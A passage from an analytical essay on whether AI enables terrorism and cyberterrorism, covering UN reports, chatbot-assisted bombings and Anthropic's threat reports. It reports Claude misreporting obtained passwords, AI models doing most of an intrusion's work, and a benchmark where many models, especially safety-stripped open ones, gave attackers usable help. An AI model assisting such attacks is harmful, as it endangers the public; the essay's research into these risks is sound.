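Denial-of-service attacks come first on the UN list. The example is Islamic State's first successful series of such attacks, reportedly launched between late 2016 and early 2017 with a tool named "Caliphate Cannon". The targets were mainly military, economic and educational. UNICRI and UNCCT thought the attacks clearly showed how serious the threat was, but they recorded no injuries, lasting damage or public alarm.

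The attacks meet the first condition of Denning's 2000 definition, because Islamic State attacked computers, and the third, because it had a political objective. It probably also wanted to intimidate. But the attacks did far less harm than she required. The closest earlier case is the Tamil guerrillas' flood of e-mails to Sri Lankan embassies. The attacks might count as terrorism under Britain's broader Terrorism Act.

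The account of Caliphate Cannon did not mention any AI either. UNICRI and UNCCT included the case because machine learning could automate some of the attacker's work. They cited as evidence a 2018 attack on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for freelance labour, in which a hacker reportedly used AI to control the machines that flooded the site with requests. They added that the site's users suffered a large data breach. A flood of requests does not by itself expose anyone's data, so either the hacker also did something else or the story is muddled.

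If Islamic State had used AI in the same way, its attacks might have become cheaper and larger, as Brundage and colleagues predicted for familiar attacks in general. They would have counted as cyberterrorism only if they had stopped something people depend on, such as an emergency phone line, and an attack that did this without AI would also have counted.

Driverless cars are a harder case, because a terrorist could use one in two ways. He could load a bomb into a car he controls and let it drive to the target, or hack somebody else's car and make it crash.

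| Case | Place in the 2018 scheme | Place in the UN report | Cyberterrorism under Denning's 2000 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliphate Cannon | Digital security | Cyber use | No, too little harm |
| Driverless car carrying a bomb | Physical security | Physical use | No, nobody attacks a computer |
| Hacked driverless car that kills people | Physical security | "Abuse" of AI, outside the sixteen uses | Yes, if the aim is political and coercive |

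The car bomb is AI-enabled terrorism, but like Collin's scenario of computer-linked bombs around a city, it is not cyberterrorism. UNICRI and UNCCT reported that British prosecutors had accused two Islamic State supporters in 2018 of planning an attack involving a driverless car. They also thought that safety features such as collision avoidance might prevent anyone from driving such a car into a crowd.

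The hacked car could meet all four of Denning's conditions. The UN list omits it because UNICRI and UNCCT distinguished using AI as a tool from abusing it, meaning attacking or manipulating somebody else's AI system. They discussed abuse separately, near the end of their threat assessment. The six "cyber" uses therefore include Islamic State's denial-of-service attacks but not the attack that most resembles what Denning had in mind. The distinction is still useful to engineers, because protecting an AI system takes different work from defending against attacks that use AI.

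Some attacks on AI are also hard to classify under Denning's definition. In 2020, hackers altered a speed-limit sign and got two Tesla models to accelerate towards 85 miles an hour instead of 35. They did not break into the cars' computers or change any stored data. This was an attack "against computers" only if deceiving a machine's sensors counts as attacking the machine. Denning had no reason to settle that question in 2000, when few machines acted on camera images.

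### Preparedness, likelihood and alarm

UNICRI and UNCCT stressed that their list did not indicate how likely any use was. They defended it as an aid to imagination, writing that without evidence, "only through speculation can adequate levels of preparedness be ensured". They cited the 9/11 Commission, which had warned in 2004 about failures of imagination and wanted the US government to make imagination a routine part of assessing terrorist threats.

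The passport item is the strongest example for the defence. Researchers had shown that software could blend two faces into one photo that would pass for either person. By 2020 some countries already required people to have their photos taken at the passport office. The precaution is fairly cheap, and it works against smugglers and fraudsters even if no terrorist ever tries to use a blended photo.

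The list as a whole is harder to defend. An agency cannot prepare equally for all sixteen items, and the list does not help it choose among them. Bioweapons aimed at an ethnic group appear alongside ordinary drones, although the accompanying text says that biotechnology researchers did not yet know how to target groups in that way. In 1999, Nelson and colleagues made a similar complaint about lists of weaknesses.

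UNICRI and UNCCT raised a related objection themselves. They quoted Renske van der Veer, who had written about terrorism and technology for two Dutch research institutes, on the "stakes and agendas" in such discussions. Consultants and companies that sell protection may benefit from alarm, and an audience without technical knowledge may not notice. The experts at the February 2021 meeting included people from the security companies Trend Micro, Malwarebytes and Link11. That is a reason to want evidence beyond the experts' impressions, though it does not show that anyone exaggerated.

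UNICRI and UNCCT made their own assessment in a chapter on intention and capability. For intention, they used Audrey Kurth Cronin's account, in which non-state groups favour weapons that are accessible, cheap, simple, effective, and easy to move and hide. They doubted that AI met this description, citing an estimate that 87 per cent of data science projects never reach production. Guns and explosives, by contrast, had worked reliably for terrorists for more than a century. But Cronin also thought that groups like weapons that have many uses, symbolic appeal and the ability to strengthen other technologies, and AI fits this second description better.

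They described Islamic State's hackers as novices running other people's programs. A group without skills could still buy them, a possibility Denning and Conway had both considered. In 2020 a Russian activist reportedly paid about $200 for access to Moscow's facial recognition system and received a detailed record of her own movements. Islamic State had also used drones successfully less than a year after first showing interest in them. These examples make it plausible that a group could obtain some AI tools, though buying a surveillance report is much easier than running a complicated attack.

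The chapter's conclusion is weaker than its analysis. UNICRI and UNCCT admitted that their findings on intention and capability were "not entirely conclusive", but advised erring on the side of caution. That may be good advice if preparing is cheap and being unprepared is deadly, but it would have been equally good if they had found less evidence, so readers can learn little from it about the size of the threat. Denning's assessment in 2000 was more informative because she ranked the threat below truck bombs.

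The experts rated three fictional scenarios on a scale from 0, "unlikely", to 5, "very likely". The highest score, 3.8, went to one in which extremists use blended passport photos to cross borders for a bombing. AI helps them only with travel, and they kill with ordinary bombs. A cyberattack on a country's vaccines scored 3.1, and drones that find and kill an activist by recognising his face scored 2.8.

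Of the three scenarios, the vaccine plot is the closest to Collin's poisoned cereal. Hackers secretly spoil a hospital's doses by tampering with its refrigeration, and people who think they are protected fall ill and die. The scenario avoids Pollitt's objection to the cereal plot, because the vaccine looks unchanged and the hackers have disabled the sensors that would alert staff. But it depends on a long series of steps, from identifying a suitable employee to ruining the prime minister with a faked recording, and each extra step should make the whole plot less likely. The experts still rated it above the drone attack, possibly because a detailed story is easier to imagine.

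The 27 participants also answered a more general question about how likely terrorists were to make malicious use of AI. Twelve (44 per cent) said "very likely" and the other 15 (56 per cent) said "somewhat likely". As reported, the question had no time limit and no minimum level of harm, so even one faked photograph posted on a supporter's channel 20 years later might have counted as malicious use.

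In June 2025, *UN says terrorist use of AI is 'very likely'* (Koithara, 2025) called the report a "new joint report" and dated it to May 2025, and the Irish news site Gript also described it as new. But the copy on the UN's website has a 2021 copyright notice and shows no sign of revision. Its main example of an advanced language model is GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It also opens with a disclaimer that its findings do not necessarily reflect the UN's views. The "very likely" in the headline matches the answer that 12 people gave at an online meeting four years earlier. By 2025 the report's finding of no clear evidence was also out of date, because terrorists had started using AI.

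## What terrorists have done with AI, 2022 to 2026

A year after the UN report, *Safeguarding Against the Misuse and Abuse of Artificial Intelligence* (Pauwels, 2022) still found no evidence that terrorists had used AI to carry out a large physical or digital attack. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later, and soon anyone with an internet connection could have a program write, translate and explain things. Since then, police, prosecutors and researchers have described terrorists and lone attackers using such programs, mostly to make propaganda or to plan ordinary violence.

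### Propaganda, translation and recruitment

Propaganda is the longest-documented terrorist use of AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 assessment by the Washington think tank CSIS, Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and the surrounding region has reportedly held AI training courses for its propagandists since 2023. The branch produced fake news bulletins after the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024. Two months later, a video showed an artificial newsreader reporting an attack in Bamiyan, Afghanistan. Using an artificial newsreader helps the group because police cannot identify or arrest it.

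Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) report in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that terrorists also use language models to translate and transcribe existing material. This may matter more than the newsreaders, because translation used to require skilled people and the audience may not know that a machine did it.

Extremists who belong to no organisation use the same tools. After a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, people used a music generator to make xenophobic songs, one with the words "hunt them down somehow". CREST's *Technology Evolves the Tactics* also describes a new TikTok account whose AI-generated protest posters quickly reached 57,000 views. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors terrorist activity online, linked that spread to networks of automated accounts, so the figure is a poor measure of how many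 people saw the posters, let alone agreed with them.

Nobody has shown that AI makes propaganda more persuasive. Glazzard and his co-authors quote a 2024 British assessment that called terrorists' efforts "predominantly low-stakes, low-impact". They suggest that jihadist groups in particular may lose credibility by relying on AI, because their followers value religious authority. They also mention an unpublished paper in which Thomas Hegghammer, a scholar of jihadism, observed that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI, apparently because they had no operational need for it. That is hard to reconcile with the fake bulletins, unless a few media workers use the technology and most other members do not.

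There is even less evidence on recruitment. CSIS notes that an al-Qaeda affiliate has reportedly produced a guide to radicalising people with chatbots, but the guide's existence is not evidence that anyone has followed it successfully. Glazzard and colleagues found no studies documenting terrorists' use of AI to send tailored messages to susceptible people.

Writers on the subject most often cite the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. The chatbot may have strengthened his resolve, but there was no recruiter, and no terrorist group had built the chatbot or directed him to it. A British court convicted him of treason rather than terrorism.

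### Chatbots and the planning of attacks

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. Seven other people suffered minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion, and Sheriff Kevin McMahill called it the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against illegal activity.

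Investigators did not treat the explosion as terrorism. The FBI described it as the apparent suicide of a decorated veteran who was struggling with post-traumatic stress disorder. Livelsberger had written that it was a "wake up call" and not a terrorist attack. His denial is weak evidence, since he also left political complaints and chose a very public target. But the authorities found no plan to coerce anyone.

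The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025 is a clearer case. Guy Edward Bartkus killed himself and injured four other people. According to an FBI affidavit, he had researched explosives with an AI chat program. Bartkus believed that people should not be brought into the world without their consent, and the FBI called the bombing an intentional act of terrorism. Prosecutors charged another man, Daniel Park, with providing material support to terrorists, alleging that he had supplied materials for the bomb. Park died in custody that June, before he could be tried.

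A third case comes from India, where the National Investigation Agency, which handles terrorism cases, filed charges in May 2026 over a bombing in Delhi the previous November. According to CSIS, the main accused, whom the agency linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, had reportedly used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making explosive devices. This is still an accusation, and ChatGPT's alleged role is no larger than YouTube's.

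| Case | Reported role of AI | How the authorities treated it | Attack on a computer system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, 2021 | Conversation about the plan | Treason | No |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Answers to questions during planning | Apparent suicide | No |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Research on explosives | Terrorism | No |
| Delhi, November 2025 | Research on explosives, along with YouTube | Terrorism | No |

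Chat records can show that an attacker used AI, but not that he needed it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a September 2025 review by David Wells, which found no public case in which AI had provided a capability that was hard to get elsewhere. As more people use chatbots for everyday tasks, investigators will find that more attackers used them, just as they find that attackers used search engines, even if the chatbots made no difference to the attacks.

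Kempkey and colleagues nevertheless make a good argument that a chatbot differs from a bomb-making manual because it can answer follow-up questions. A human mentor can too, but he may be an informer, or the police may be listening. A chatbot gives some of the same help without involving another person. It does not obtain materials, though, and the allegations against Park suggest that Bartkus relied on another person for those.

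Using a chatbot can also leave evidence. In both American cases, investigators recovered records of AI use that helped to explain what had happened, but they found these records only after the explosions.

### The UN's claims in 2026

In 2021 UNICRI and UNCCT found "no clear evidence" that terrorist organisations were using AI. In February 2026, speakers at a Security Council meeting on Islamic State listed "advanced artificial intelligence" among the group's tools, along with cryptocurrencies, drones and "cybertools" (United Nations, *Terrorists' Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability*). Alexandre Zouev, the acting head of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, told the meeting that the threat from Islamic State had "increased steadily" since August (UN News, 2026). He meant the threat as a whole, including the group's expansion in Africa, and did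 not attribute the increase to AI alone.

Secretary-General António Guterres went further at a UN counter-terrorism conference on 29 June. He said that terrorists had become adept at exploiting AI, digital platforms and unmanned weapons, and that "these tools have supercharged their ability to recruit, finance, and plan attacks". IANS's *AI, digital platforms super-charging terrorist capabilities* (2026) includes no example from him. His claim groups AI with drones and social media, which terrorists have used for much longer, so it could be true even if AI had contributed very little. At the same conference, Zouev said that groups were becoming more sophisticated, and UN News named AI as one of the reasons.

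Natalia Gherman was more specific on 11 September, when the Security Council marked the 25th anniversary of the attacks on the United States. She heads the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate, which helps the Council monitor what governments do about terrorism. According to Xinhua's *Terrorism becomes more fragmented and diffuse* (2026), she said terrorists used new technologies to recruit, plan attacks, gather intelligence and raise money. But she mentioned AI by name only when discussing the recruitment of children and young people online, and she described no individual cases.

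The Council adopted a presidential statement the same day, its first on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that members had held tense talks over how to refer to new technology. The Council expressed deep concern about the growing use of "new technologies for terrorist purposes". According to Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026), it singled out the internet and drones, but not AI. It also mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure, which it expected to come from drones rather than hackers. All 15 members must agree to a presidential statement, which may help explain the general wording.

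Two remarks by Zouev in November were more modest than Guterres's. In Samarkand he said that Islamic State's Afghan branch used AI for propaganda, according to Daryo's *Digital Transformation Reshaping Global Security Environment, UN Official States*, which summarises a report by Uzbek state media. Researchers have documented examples of this. On 19 November he spoke of terrorist groups' heightened interest in AI, rather than their use of it, and said that this interest created serious risks, as Fetisova (2026) reported for the Russian newspaper Izvestia in *UN Warns of Serious Threat from Terrorists' Use of AI*.

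The Palm Springs and Delhi investigations support Guterres's claim that terrorists use AI in planning, but not that it has "supercharged" them. There is much less evidence for his claim about finance. CSIS explains how AI could help terrorists with fraud and fake charities, but cites no group that has raised money this way.

### How the cases fit the definition

None of the recorded uses is cyberterrorism, because none involved an attack on a computer system, which is Denning's first condition. The attackers in Palm Springs and Delhi used explosives, and the propagandists made videos. Palm Springs is a reasonable example of AI-enabled terrorism if the chat program helped Bartkus at all, and the Delhi case would be another if prosecutors prove their allegations.

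The officers at the Naval Postgraduate School regarded gathering public information from the web as library research, so they might not have counted asking a chatbot questions even as "cyberterror support". The main difference between the two is that a chatbot can adapt its answer to the person asking.

Glazzard and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that nobody could yet confidently attribute any destructive cyberattack, with or without AI, to a terrorist organisation. CSIS described no such attack in July either, although it noted that hackers linked to Iran had targeted infrastructure. The May finding covers only destructive attacks by organisations, so it excludes Islamic State's stolen list of US personnel, which destroyed nothing, and any attack by a person acting alone.

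### Whether AI removes the skill barrier

Sceptics had long attributed the absence of cyberterrorism partly to terrorists' lack of skill. Nelson and colleagues estimated that a group starting from nothing would need six to ten years to become capable of mass disruption. An AI system that could do the technical work would shorten that time. It would also weaken Conway's objection that hired hackers might be informers, because the group could run the system on its own computer instead of hiring someone.

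Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, described two relevant criminal cases in its *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025. In one, a hacker used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it unless they paid. Anthropic considered this person sophisticated, so the case mainly shows that AI lets one skilled attacker do the work of several. In the other, someone used Claude to make ransomware and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. This person apparently could not have written working ransomware without Claude, so the case is better evidence that AI reduces the skill an attacker needs. It also suggests that a terrorist group could buy tools it could not make itself.

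States have used AI in similar ways. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its AI model Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work. By July 2026 the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, was reporting that AI agents could find weaknesses and carry out intrusions with little human help, as Kempkey and colleagues note.

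Anthropic could close these attackers' accounts, but it could not have cut them off if they had been running an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Running the largest models takes expensive hardware, but a group can rent it.

The safeguards on these models are also weak. In a benchmark that Tech Against Terrorism published in the summer of 2026, about a third of the answers from 27 leading models would have given an attacker usable help, and open models with their safety controls removed complied with almost every request, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026). The test used almost 2,500 single prompts, so a determined user who kept asking might get more. It did not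 measure whether a user could then carry out an attack.

AI has lowered the skill needed for cyberattacks and will probably keep lowering it. How much this matters for cyberterrorism depends on what other obstacles remain. The criminals in Anthropic's cases wanted money and the Chinese group wanted information, so neither needed to cause physical harm. Someone who breaks into a water company's office network still has to reach the equipment that treats the water, understand it, and get past the staff and safety devices that would catch a dangerous change. AI can help with some of these steps, but a successful data theft does not show that it can manage all of them.

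AI has not yet transformed ordinary cybercrime either, according to research from early 2026 that Glazzard and colleagues cite. Criminals have more practice at hacking than terrorists and a stronger reason to do it, so a large effect would likely appear among them first. This is useful evidence, but it may not hold, because the models have improved since then.

Terrorists' preference for proven weapons is a stronger objection. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks over the past decade, according to CSIS. A group that tries something new and fails loses money and standing, and may expose its members. AI does not obviously change that calculation, because it makes the old methods easier too. As far as investigators have reported, the suspects in Palm Springs and Delhi asked general-purpose AI programs about explosives.

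Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* criticises the habit of treating extremists as quick and skilful adopters of every new technology. The paper is right that availability does not guarantee use, but Islamic State did take up drones once cheap ones worked well enough. If AI made cyberattacks as dependable as guns, terrorists' preference for proven weapons would no longer keep them from using such attacks.

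Defenders also use AI. CSIS describes agencies using it to translate intercepted calls, search large collections of data and find people recruiting online. CSIS also warns that such systems will sometimes flag innocent people and that officials may trust them too much. Software companies can use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do, but a patch helps only if somebody installs it, and a small water authority may be slow to install it.

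CSIS expects the result to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with less capable attackers becoming modestly more competent. It bases this more on propaganda and physical attacks than on hacking, so the forecast is only indirect evidence about cyberterrorism. CSIS also says Iran could use AI to find weaknesses in computer systems for the armed groups it supports, but thinks fear of escalation would keep such help limited. Attackers who received this help would be hard to classify because of their ties to a state, as in the Aliquippa case.

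Kempkey and colleagues are somewhat more worried. They treat total harm as the number of attempted attacks, multiplied by the share that succeed and the harm each success causes. In the near term, they see a "realistic possibility" that AI planning help will increase both attempts and the share that succeed. On the British intelligence scale they use, that means a chance of roughly 40 to 50 per cent. They think an increase in the harm per success is unlikely for now. As AI agents improve, they expect attempts and the success rate to rise, and consider greater harm per success a realistic possibility. They stress that they are not estimating the size of any of these increases.

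Their claim of a consensus that advanced AI would make catastrophic terrorism more likely is weaker than it looks. One of the two sources they cite is the UN's 2021 poll, which had no question about catastrophes and took place 21 months before the release of ChatGPT.

A lower skill barrier may matter most for individuals rather than established groups. CSIS points out that even very violent organisations have supporters they would not want to harm. It worries more about cults and what the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who want society to collapse and have no supporters to lose. Denning had a similar concern about Aum Shinrikyo, which combined technical skill with a wish to kill. AI could give some of that skill to a person acting alone. If that person used it to shut down a hospital's computers and patients died, the harm would be grave enough for Denning's definition, but investigators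 would still have to decide whether the attacker had meant to coerce anyone.
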